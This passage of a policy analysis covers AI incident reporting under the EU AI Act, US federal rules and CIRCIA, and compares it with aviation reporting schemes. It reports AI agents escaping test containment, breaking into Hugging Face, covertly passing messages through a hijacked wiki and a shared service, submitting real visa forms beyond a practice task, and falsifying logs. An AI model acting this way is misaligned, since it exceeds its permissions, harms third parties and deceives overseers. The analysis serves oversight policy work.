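In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, a 2026 article for the legal site Lawfare, Herbosch and Hannes Bastians argue that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The duty applies only if the break-in was a serious incident and the Act covered the models that carried it out.

The guidelines make it fairly easy to call the break-in a serious incident. Without them, the AI Office would have to show either that taking private code and credentials counted as serious harm to property or that it exposed personal data in breach of European privacy law, and both might be difficult to show.

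It is harder to show that the Act covered the models. OpenAI never sold the research prototype, but it has since released GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. That release gives the AI Office a link to the market that it would lack if the prototype had acted alone. The Act's preamble also offers some support for coverage. Under the preamble, the duties don't apply to a model used only for inessential internal processes, provided it doesn't affect people's rights. A model that breaks into a platform with European users might well affect their rights. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model falls outside the Act because they keep it in-house.

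A similar attack could easily escape the duty if the agents ran only on a prototype that the company never released, or if the victim had no European customers. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, for instance, seems to have had no effect on the EU market. The June takeover of OpenAI's package service, which stayed inside the company, would probably have gone unreported too. Whether the AI Office learns of a containment failure would depend partly on where the agents happened to go, which has little to do with how badly containment failed.

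### The exemption for research and testing

The Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market or in service. Küsters therefore concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an August commentary for the think tank cep, that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting duty. He calls the gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests before release. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, finds the same gap in the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, and a "provider" is someone who puts a model on the market. On this reading, OpenAI would not need the exemption.

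Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent had been put into service because it escaped from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which recounts the Euronews story, reports that a Commission official disagreed. The official said the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

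The exemption does not cover testing in the real world, and MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it is unclear how this exception applies when a model escapes from a contained test. The Commission could argue that the exception applies, since the agents plainly acted on real systems. But its drafters were probably thinking of planned trials, and OpenAI did not plan a real-world test.

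Scannell and Küsters seem to have the better argument on the law's wording, at least for the prototype, but the Commission has the better argument on its purpose. It would be strange for a law meant to control systemic risks to ignore an attack on a European company's data until the attacking model went on sale. No court has decided the question. Küsters suggests that the Commission settle it in advance by explaining in the code or in guidance how companies should report incidents in pre-release tests. This would help companies that want to comply, but new guidance can't widen the Act any more than the existing guidelines can, so only an amendment would remove the doubt.

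### The Commission's powers since August 2

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and restrict their sale in the EU. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also impose these fines for refusing to take corrective measures or supplying incomplete information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

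A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of €600 million, hundreds of times the $1 million maximum in California. Even a one-in-twenty chance of that fine is an expected loss of €30 million, enough that concealing an incident isn't worth the risk if the duty clearly applies. The expected loss is much smaller if the company can plausibly argue that the Act doesn't cover its tests.

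The break-in ended almost three weeks before these powers took effect. It is unclear whether the Commission could fine OpenAI for its conduct in July, but an incomplete answer to a later request could itself be grounds for a fine.

The power to demand documents is more useful here than the power to evaluate models, because capability tests reveal little about containment. The Commission at least seems aware that a company could interfere with its tests, since its draft rules would let it make providers switch off any logging that could track an evaluation. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed this provision in April, because a provider that watched the testing could adapt its model to the tests.

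The AI Office will also need staff to use these powers. The Next Web counted 36 people in the enforcement unit in July, and Huxiu reports that more than 30 providers received the first requests for information, which works out to about one official per provider. GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require an outside investigation after an incident, so this unit must do much of the checking of a company's account of what happened.

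### Enforcement up to early December

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office under the Act. On August 29 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed that the office had sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models.

In September two other OpenAI incidents raised doubts about how the company interpreted its duty. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages, producing about 18,000 posts. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the wiki but wouldn't say when, according to a Reuters story cited by The Next Web. His confirmation is hard to reconcile with Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18, which says OpenAI had not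 reported the incident.

Euractiv found that OpenAI had filed no report on an incident at RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv took the missing report as a sign that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. That is plausible, but if OpenAI's description is accurate, even a broad interpretation might not have covered the incident.

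On October 14, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said on October 14 that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of.

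Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of December 6, the Commission had announced no formal proceeding, found no violation and imposed no fine on either company.

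Bloomberg's sources said the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Because that theory concerns how the companies managed risk, the Commission could pursue it even if both had met their reporting duties in full. The Commission would still have to overcome the research exemption.

### What the inquiry could do to candor

The evidence does not clearly show that OpenAI was investigated because it reported an incident. The AI Office found fault with documents the companies had supplied voluntarily, and it is unclear whether these included OpenAI's official notice. By then, the office also had plenty of other information about the break-in, including OpenAI's published report and METR's.

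Even so, both companies that Bloomberg named had published long accounts of their failures. Bloomberg did not name Google, which had kept quiet until a newspaper called. The difference may have nothing to do with disclosure, and Google reportedly received a request for information too. But a lawyer who noticed the pattern might advise a client to report only what outsiders already knew, or to argue that an incident during testing falls outside the Act. The fines for incomplete information could also lead companies to delay reporting until they were sure of every detail.

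The Commission's reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This protects companies much less than a safe harbor would, because the Commission can still open an inquiry based on the facts in the report. The research exemption makes the problem worse because, if Scannell is right about the law, OpenAI's notice was voluntary and the Commission would be pursuing a company that told it more than it had to.

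Scrutiny could also improve reports, because companies have a reason to be precise if it spares them months of questions. Regnier said in September that the reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take.

An invented example shows when this would work. Suppose an inquiry costs a company 10. A vague report leads to an inquiry half the time, for an expected cost of 5. A full report leads to an inquiry only a fifth of the time, but it also gives plaintiffs material that costs the company another 2, for a total of 4. Staying silent carries a one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 60, for an expected cost of 6. The company therefore reports fully. If the regulator opened inquiries just as often after full reports as after vague ones, a full report would cost 7 and the company would send a vague one. If instead the chance of discovery fell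 to one in twenty, silence would cost only 3 and the company would report nothing.

The AI Office therefore has to treat companies that file fuller reports visibly better, and it needs a way to learn about incidents that companies don't disclose. So far it has relied on others for that information. Outside researchers found the wiki, and the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent advisers, told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported.

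Later filings could show which effect is stronger. If companies start promptly reporting incidents that no outsider has found, and describe specific repairs, the scrutiny is probably helping. Repeated reports filed only after press coverage, or more claims that the research exemption applies, would suggest the opposite.

Another useful measure is the share of incidents discovered by outsiders that companies had already reported. Suppose researchers expose ten incidents in a year, and developers had already reported six of them to the AI Office. If the next year's figure were three out of ten, developers would probably be detecting fewer incidents or reporting fewer of those they detect. Only the Commission has the reports needed to calculate this, but it could publish the totals without revealing what any company wrote.

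## Reporting to US federal agencies

On October 9, 2026, a White House task force told AI companies they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The EU can enforce its own reporting duty with large fines, but Congress has passed no law requiring frontier developers to report control incidents. Federal law does have separate rules on reporting cyberattacks for operators of critical infrastructure and for publicly traded companies, and the two sets of rules treat the companies that report very differently.

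### The task force's demand

The demand followed a failure at Anthropic, which had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy did not load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, according to Hoefer, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic told the department on October 8 and published its account the next day.

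The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had set up shortly before, responded at once. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the force called disclosure a national-security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement. The force's leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the move as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

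A White House statement cannot create a legal duty unless a statute supports it. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad federal requirement to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. A developer that did not report to the task force would therefore probably break no law. If it did report, knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency would be a crime, even though the report was voluntary.

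Companies still have some practical reason to comply with the demand. The government buys AI products, and the Fable directive showed in June that it can shut one down within days. But a company can't tell in advance what the task force would do to it, or which incidents are serious enough to report. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's four leaders, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that misrepresent the safety of their products. A candid report to the task force could show that a company's public promises were wrong.

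### What existed by early December

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That period ends on February 12, 2027. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, is responsible for building the reporting system. The system is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). These would include attacks by outsiders and AI agents that break their limits. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

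Michael's system would fill a gap in the government's earlier plans. The White House's framework for testing models before release, finished in August, had no process for public incident reporting (Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026)).

Michael reported progress on November 12 but had apparently not published a process by early December. Accounts of the November meeting differ on whether the task force recommended legal protection or only discussed it, a difference that matters to developers. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relying on Reuters, says members discussed how to get operators in banking, energy and emergency services to disclose attacks without worrying about legal consequences. It describes no new legal protection. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's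 site, says the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report critical incidents. According to the post, an official said existing standards for taking action might discourage information sharing.

The Reuters version is safer to rely on. Some written advice to regulators seems to exist, since *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) reported on a White House memo on December 8. But even the more generous version would protect developers only from federal agencies. It would not stop a state attorney general such as Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI four days after the meeting, from suing, nor would it stop a company whose servers an agent had damaged.

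The task force has moved faster on audits. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on December 3 the task force and the companies that signed the White House accord agreed on deadlines for its four main goals, including hiring outside auditors by the end of the month. The accord remains nonbinding. Its four layers of control don't include reporting to the government, so an auditor could find an incident before Michael's office had a procedure for receiving it.

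An older law, passed in 2015, shields companies from some lawsuits when they share technical signs of a cyberattack, or ways of defending against one, with each other or the government. It expires on December 11, and associations of infrastructure operators have asked Congress to extend it for ten years (Geller (2026), in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Renewal would help a developer warn others about a flaw its agents had exploited, but it would do less to protect a developer explaining why its staff had let a test continue after an alert, because that explanation is neither a technical sign of an attack nor a defense.

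### The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA

The most detailed federal document is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published on October 16, 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. The practices cover control incidents and near misses.

Several of the practices seem to respond to what happened at OpenAI over the summer. The agencies advise developers to use single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning machines discarded after a task, and to limit agents to intended communication channels. Developers should also look for places where an agent could leave something for later. In May, OpenAI's agents had used a shared software service as a message board, and rebuilding the service for every run would have erased their notes. The agencies also recommend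 drills, a severity scale for incidents, and a channel through which outsiders can report an agent that has reached their systems.

According to Hoefer's summary, the guidance calls for preserved evidence, a reconstruction of what the agents did and tamper-resistant logs after an incident. A developer could, for example, send each record immediately to a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't let agents alter old ones. Without such logs, an investigator may believe records that the agents have falsified. METR's team found successful falsification in about 7 percent of the OpenAI transcripts it evaluated.

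The developer should then carry out a root-cause analysis, working backwards from the harm to find what made each step possible. The agents got into Hugging Face partly with login credentials that other people had left exposed. They could use those credentials because they had got back onto the internet on July 8, a day after OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. When OpenAI resumed the tests, the leaders responsible for incidents did not know that the agents had been sending one another messages. An analysis that stopped at the credentials would lead only to new passwords, which wouldn't fix the failure of communication among OpenAI's staff.

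An after-action report records what the analysis found and what the company will change. The developer is also supposed to verify and strengthen its containment before letting agents run again. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, adds that the guidance calls for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after being briefed on the risks. That might have helped at OpenAI on July 7, because someone would first have had to brief the executives on the June alert.

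Near misses are harder to handle. Johnson reports that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. If each came with a few near misses, the three agencies could receive far more reports than anyone could read. The agencies left severity scores for future work, so for now each company has to invent its own scale. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also leaves for future work how to collect evidence, share information and divide responsibility between developers and users.

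Voluntary guidance cannot stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its root-cause analysis, and a plaintiff might even cite the guidance as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. Companies therefore have reason to follow the advice on containment but to be nervous about the advice on writing things down. They may also wonder who will see their reports. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI), which co-wrote the practices, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. After the Fable directive, a developer might reasonably prefer to report to people further from politics.

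### CIRCIA, the 2022 law on cyber incidents

Congress has already passed a reporting law with strong protections, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It will require covered companies to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

In return, the act restricts what others can do with the report. No one can use it as evidence in court or obtain it through discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit demands the other's documents. The same applies to drafts and other records the company created solely to prepare it. Federal, state and local agencies may not use information they obtained only from the report to regulate or punish the company, unless the agency accepts reports to CISA in place of reports to itself. The reports are also exempt from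 federal and state public-records laws, and sending one to CISA doesn't waive the company's legal privileges.

The act does not protect the underlying facts. If it had covered OpenAI's June incident, California's lawyers could not have obtained a memo written only for CISA about the decision to let the test continue. That would have been real protection for OpenAI, since the memo would have shown the lawyers exactly which messages to ask for. But the act would not have protected the alert itself, the staff's messages about it or any analysis that engineers had also written for their own use, even if OpenAI had reported these to CISA.

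A company that doesn't report loses much of this protection. CISA can ask it for information, then issue a subpoena, and finally have the attorney general take it to court. If the answers to a subpoena suggest grounds for enforcement or prosecution, CISA may pass them to the attorney general or a federal regulator, who may use them. This arrangement is sensible because it leaves a company better off reporting an incident promptly than waiting for CISA to ask.

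CIRCIA probably covers frontier developers, but mostly as victims, because the duty to report falls on the company that experiences the incident. It applies to companies in 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, which include information technology but not AI. Within those sectors, CISA's 2024 proposal would cover any company that exceeds the federal size limit for a small business, as the large developers surely do. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the developer would have to report the loss within 72 hours. California's law requires a report of stolen weights only if somebody dies or is injured.

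When a developer's agents attack another company, the attacked company would have the duty to report. After the Hugging Face break-in, the report would have come from a victim that did not know whose agents had attacked it. It is less clear whether a developer would have to report that an agent had taken over the developer's own machines. The takeover could count as a substantial incident, but the proposal excludes attacks carried out in good faith at the request of a system's owner. That exclusion was meant for ordinary security tests, and lawyers could dispute whether it covers an agent that goes beyond its test.

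More than four years after Congress passed the act, none of these reporting duties is in force, because CISA has not finished the rule that would activate them. The agency missed its statutory deadline, and a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security caused further delay, according to SC Media. CISA then aimed to finish in September. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reported late that month that key details were still uncertain. In November the rule was still waiting for White House review. A new AI law meant to provide early warnings could face a similar delay. The FRONTIER Act would give a new office 180 days to write its rules.

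### The SEC's rule for public companies

Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has required publicly traded companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and the likely effect on the business. Anyone can read the filing, including the attackers and people thinking of suing.

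The SEC's rule lets companies leave out technical details that would hinder their response. The attorney general can also delay a filing that would put national security or public safety at substantial risk. But the rule offers nothing like CIRCIA's protection, and shareholders regularly sue over what companies disclose. The SEC is trying to inform investors, so keeping the filings out of court would defeat much of the rule's purpose.

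Google's parent, Alphabet, was already subject to this rule when Google kept quiet about its three break-ins, but the silence may not have violated it. The rule defines an incident as an event that endangers the company's own systems or information, so an agent that damages only other people's computers may not qualify. Materiality also depends on the size of the company. A loss of $1 billion, enough to count as a catastrophe under California's law, would be less than 0.3 percent of Alphabet's yearly revenue, although damage to its reputation could make an incident material.

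The rule would apply to other frontier developers once they listed their shares. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, and OpenAI's executives were reportedly preparing for one in July. A smaller company that depends on its reputation for safety might judge an escape to be material when Alphabet would not. The four days start only when the company decides that the incident is material. It must decide without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, but it has no deadline for discovering it.

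| | Status in early December 2026 | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task force's demand | No penalty named | Incidents involving a company's models | Immediately | Unclear |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary | Control incidents and near misses | None that binds | The three agencies |
| CIRCIA | Law passed, rule unfinished | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom payment | CISA, and other agencies for limited purposes |
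| SEC rule | In force | A cyber incident that is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | Everyone |

A control incident that stays inside a private company, as OpenAI's did in June, gives the earliest warning but might trigger neither of the two legal duties.

### What Congress could add

Congress is considering a bill that would require developers to report dangerous model behavior, such as an attempt to escape human supervision. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to Merken and Scarcella. Developers would have to report an attempt even if it harmed no one. That is a better trigger for early warning than California's, which requires harm or a material increase in catastrophic risk. But the definition is so broad that it could also produce thousands of trivial reports unless the bill set a minimum level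 of seriousness. Another Senate proposal would let the Secretary of Commerce demand evidence that a company had taken reasonable precautions.

Thallam's case for reporting in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (2026) doesn't depend on believing the companies' claims about their models. He argues that the summer's failures came from faulty test environments, that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them, and that Congress could plausibly set up a reporting regime in response. His account fits Anthropic's first break-ins well, since they began with a connection that somebody had left open. It fits OpenAI's failures less well, because older standards cover isolating the network and following up the alert but were not written for hundreds of agents that leave one another notes.

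If Thallam is mostly right, a federal report could begin with questions that any security team can answer, such as what the agent could connect to and who saw the first alert. That would make reports easier to file and compare.

In 2024, Thallam and his co-authors had already proposed a voluntary national hub for reports of AI failures, accidents and security breaches (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, *Message Incoming*, 2024). They asked whether a lab that discovered a dangerous capability would tell the world, notify the government confidentially or quietly fix the problem, and where a whistleblower could go. The events of 2026 partly answered these questions, as developers did some of each. A hub would at least have given them somewhere to report, though Google's silence suggests that this isn't always enough.

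GovAI went further in September, making seven recommendations for state and EU reporting rules that would work equally well in a federal law. Four of them would broaden what the government learns. They cover near misses, incidents in training and internal use, independent investigations, and the data developers must keep.

GovAI also wants more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something. Hugging Face spent several days investigating an attack by an agent it could not identify, and a reporting law is of limited use to a victim who doesn't know which company to ask. Under GovAI's proposal, developers would also have to plan how to fix each failure, someone would check that they had made the changes, and other companies would hear about the lessons. This addresses a weakness in laws that require nothing after the report.

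The remaining recommendation is to pilot safe harbors to encourage candid, early reports. A pilot makes sense because nobody knows how much protection AI companies need before they report more. But it would be hard to run as a proper experiment because the United States has only about five frontier developers. Comparing two protected companies with the other three would reveal little, since one bad month at one company could decide the result.

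Varying the protection by type of incident would be more informative. The government could protect reports of near misses for a year, leave the rules for break-ins unchanged, and see whether near-miss reports rose faster. It should also count how many transcripts each company searched. If near-miss reports doubled while the number of transcripts searched stayed the same, companies would probably be disclosing more of what they already found, but if both doubled, they would be searching more.

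Any temporary protection has to keep covering reports that companies filed while it was in force, even after it expires. Lawsuits often begin years after an event, so protection that ended entirely after 12 months would do almost nothing for a company that reported in the eleventh month.

### How to design a safe harbor

The most important choice is whether to keep only the report out of court or also the facts in it. CIRCIA protects only the report, so a victim can still prove the same facts from logs, emails and witnesses. If a law protected the facts too, a company could hide its negligence by reporting it. For example, a developer that had ignored ten alerts would list all ten in its report, and the people its AI agents harmed could never use them as evidence.

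A middle position is to forbid regulators to use the report itself but let them act on evidence from elsewhere. CIRCIA seems to allow this, since its restriction on regulators applies to information they obtained "solely" through a report. A regulator that reads about an ignored alert could still learn from the report which logs to request. A stricter law could also ban evidence that investigators found by following the report. This would reassure companies but lead to long arguments over whether the government would have found a log anyway. For AI incidents, where the developer holds nearly all the evidence, such a ban could come close to full immunity.

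A safe harbor must also specify whom it restrains. Federal agencies are the easiest to restrain, because the president can direct many of them and Congress can bind them all. Only Congress could stop state attorneys general and private plaintiffs from using the reports, and it has no power over the European Commission, so a company with European customers would still face some risk from anything it wrote. Victims' claims should be treated differently from regulators' penalties, because the victims of an attack did not choose the risk. A developer that tells the government about a break-in should still have to compensate the company whose data its agents took. A law could reduce fines for developers that report promptly without reducing what they owe victims.

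Reasonable conditions for the protection would require the developer to report on time, tell affected parties, preserve its logs and fix the fault. A knowingly false report would lose the protection. If the deadline were 72 hours after discovery, Anthropic's first three break-ins could have qualified, since the company found them by July 24 and began notifying victims on July 27, but it would also have needed to tell the government by then. OpenAI's Medicare case would not have qualified, because the company waited 29 days after documenting the incident.

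A safe harbor that protects too much can remove a developer's financial reason to prevent break-ins. Suppose, using invented numbers, that better containment costs a developer 4 and cuts the chance of a break-in from 30 percent to 10 percent. If a break-in costs the company 30 in fines and damages, better containment saves it 6 on average, so the company makes the improvement. Suppose also that a candid report would add 5 to the cost of a break-in by making the company's carelessness easier to prove. A safe harbor that removes only that 5 leaves the saving at 6, and the company still improves its containment. If the safe harbor also forgave enough fines and damages to bring the cost of a break-in below 20, the saving would fall below 4, and the company would do better to accept the risk and report each break-in.

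The safe harbor could therefore depend partly on what the company did before the incident, in line with the economic argument for lighter penalties for companies that monitor properly. Congress could reserve it for developers that followed the main federal practices, such as keeping tamper-resistant logs and checking containment before a restart. Congress could also refuse protection when a failure recurred after the company had promised to fix it. Someone would have to verify both conditions for the regulator, and the company's own report would be weak evidence, so the safe harbor would work best alongside a controls audit.

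## What reporting rules did in aviation, pollution control and medicine

It is too early to know how AI companies would respond to a safe harbor, but pilots, air traffic controllers, factory owners and hospital staff have reported their mistakes under similar promises for decades. The evidence is fairly good that people report more when nobody can use the report to punish or embarrass them. The evidence on what a legal duty adds is much weaker, because governments have often introduced the duty and the protection together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

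### Why American pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. The crew had misread an ambiguous procedure. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and barely missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots and told the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but no established channel carried the warning to other airlines, according to *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System* (Finlayson and Ims, 1983), a study for the US nuclear regulator.

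The FAA started a reporting scheme in May 1975 and offered not to discipline people who reported on time, but few came forward. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, attributes this partly to pilots' and controllers' belief that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they supplied for an earlier study of near collisions. The FAA therefore asked NASA to take over. NASA does aviation research but cannot fine pilots or suspend their licenses. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on April 15, 1976.

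A lawyer or pilot at NASA screened each report first. NASA sent reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, and neither kind got protection. For the rest, an analyst could phone the reporter with questions before removing the names of people and airlines. NASA then mailed back the strip of the form that identified the reporter, who could use it to prove they had filed a report. By early 1983 NASA had received over 32,000 reports and knew of no breach of confidentiality.

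NASA's system received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. It later received more than 5,000 a year, although its designers had expected 2,000. Eisenbraun cites testimony that reporting rose about tenfold when NASA took over from the FAA. The FAA had already offered to waive discipline, so the change of recipient probably explains much of the increase. It must also have helped that the pilots' and controllers' organizations, most of which had opposed the FAA's scheme, agreed to recommend NASA's to their members.

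### The dispute over immunity

In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, the system's director, Reynard, distinguishes two protections. "Use immunity" stops the FAA from using a report against the people in it. "Transactional immunity" spares someone who has reported an incident from the penalty, even if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. At first, a single report protected everyone involved.

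In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish transactional immunity. He said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. A congressman who examined the blocked cases replied that about 28 percent of them were blocked because the FAA had not asked NASA within 45 days whether a report existed.

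The two sides compromised. Since July 1979, a report has protected only the person who files it, and that person must prove it was filed within ten days. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

The compromise offers a rough test of how much the wider immunity mattered. NASA had received 16,000 reports by March 1979, about 5,500 a year. It received about the same number again by January 1983, a little over 4,000 a year. The fall of about a quarter might reflect the narrower immunity, but it might also reflect the government's firing of thousands of controllers for striking in 1981, since controllers had sent almost half of the early reports. The narrower immunity evidently did no lasting damage to reporting. It later grew to about 32,000 reports a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety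 Reporting System*, and NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* puts the total so far at over two million.

Reynard concluded that a reporting system could conceivably succeed without transactional immunity, but that use immunity was essential. The numbers fit that view reasonably well. Reynard's view also suggests that CIRCIA, which keeps the report but not the underlying facts out of court, may offer enough protection to keep people reporting.

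Reports of near misses fell sharply after the FAA ended an earlier scheme's protection for reporters altogether. The agency promised immunity to people who reported near misses from January 1968 and withdrew the promise on December 31, 1971, according to its chronology, quoted in Brown's *FAA History Lesson* (2007). *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety* gives an average of 1,620 reports a year under immunity and 231 in 1972. Actual near misses are very unlikely to have fallen by 86 percent in a year.

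Still, the FAA ended the promise because it thought it had learned enough, so it may also have stopped encouraging people to report. Accounts of the scheme also conflict. Finlayson and Ims say pilots were apathetic about it because they doubted the promise, which is hard to reconcile with 1,620 reports a year.

American aviation has compulsory reporting too. FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* explains that aircraft operators must report accidents and certain incidents to the National Transportation Safety Board. This rule mostly covers events that are hard to hide, while NASA receives reports of mistakes that often only the people involved know about. Reynard, who ran a voluntary system and so was hardly neutral, thought compulsory systems might collect more reports but that the reports could be superficial.

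### Denmark's 65-fold increase

In 1997, before Danish aviation had a reporting law, the country's freedom-of-information act forced the aviation regulator to disclose the contents of its incident reports. The regulator received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors. As far as the presentation shows, neither the reporting duties nor the penalties had changed, so the drop is some of the clearest evidence that publicity discourages reporting. But this is a single comparison between two years, and the accident investigators had also stopped passing information to the regulator.

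A Danish law that took effect in August 2001 made reporting compulsory for pilots, controllers, mechanics and certified airports. People who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. People can be fined for failing to report or for revealing a reporter's identity. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps this immunity only by reporting it too, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). A controller who stays silent takes a considerable risk, because the pilot must also report.

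People often cite the rise in reports from Danish air traffic controllers as proof that immunity works. GAIN Working Group E, an aviation safety group, says controllers filed 980 reports in the first year under Denmark's law, compared with 15 the year before. The figure of 980 is plausible. In ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), Denmark said it received 3,617 reports in 2002, about 24 percent of them, or roughly 870, on air traffic control.

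The comparison with 15 is misleading, though. The working group also gives 15 as the previous year's number of reported losses of separation, which occur when two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Controllers seem to have reported little else before the new rules, which also covered equipment failures, departures from procedure and several other kinds of event. Reports of lost separation rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, so on a like-for-like comparison reporting roughly tripled, which is still a large increase but far less than 65-fold.

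Pilots already had a voluntary system, and their reports rose by more than 75 percent. That increase is probably a better guide to the effect of replacing a country's voluntary system with a compulsory, protected one.

Neither figure shows how much the duty contributed, because Denmark introduced the duty, the immunity and the confidentiality at once. The air traffic service also briefed every controller and set up a department to investigate reports and tell the people who filed them what it had found. The fall in 1998 suggests that confidentiality mattered a good deal. Denmark didn't try a duty without protection, which might have achieved much less.

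There is some evidence that the reports made flying safer. The regulator noticed many cases in which aircraft might have strayed onto a runway and began a campaign in late 2002. Reported cases among private pilots rose to 52 in 2003 and then fell to 9 by 2006. Reports of all kinds averaged about 3,700 a year over this period, so the fall probably didn't happen just because pilots stopped reporting. But the numbers are small, and most of the problem was at one airport with a complicated layout.

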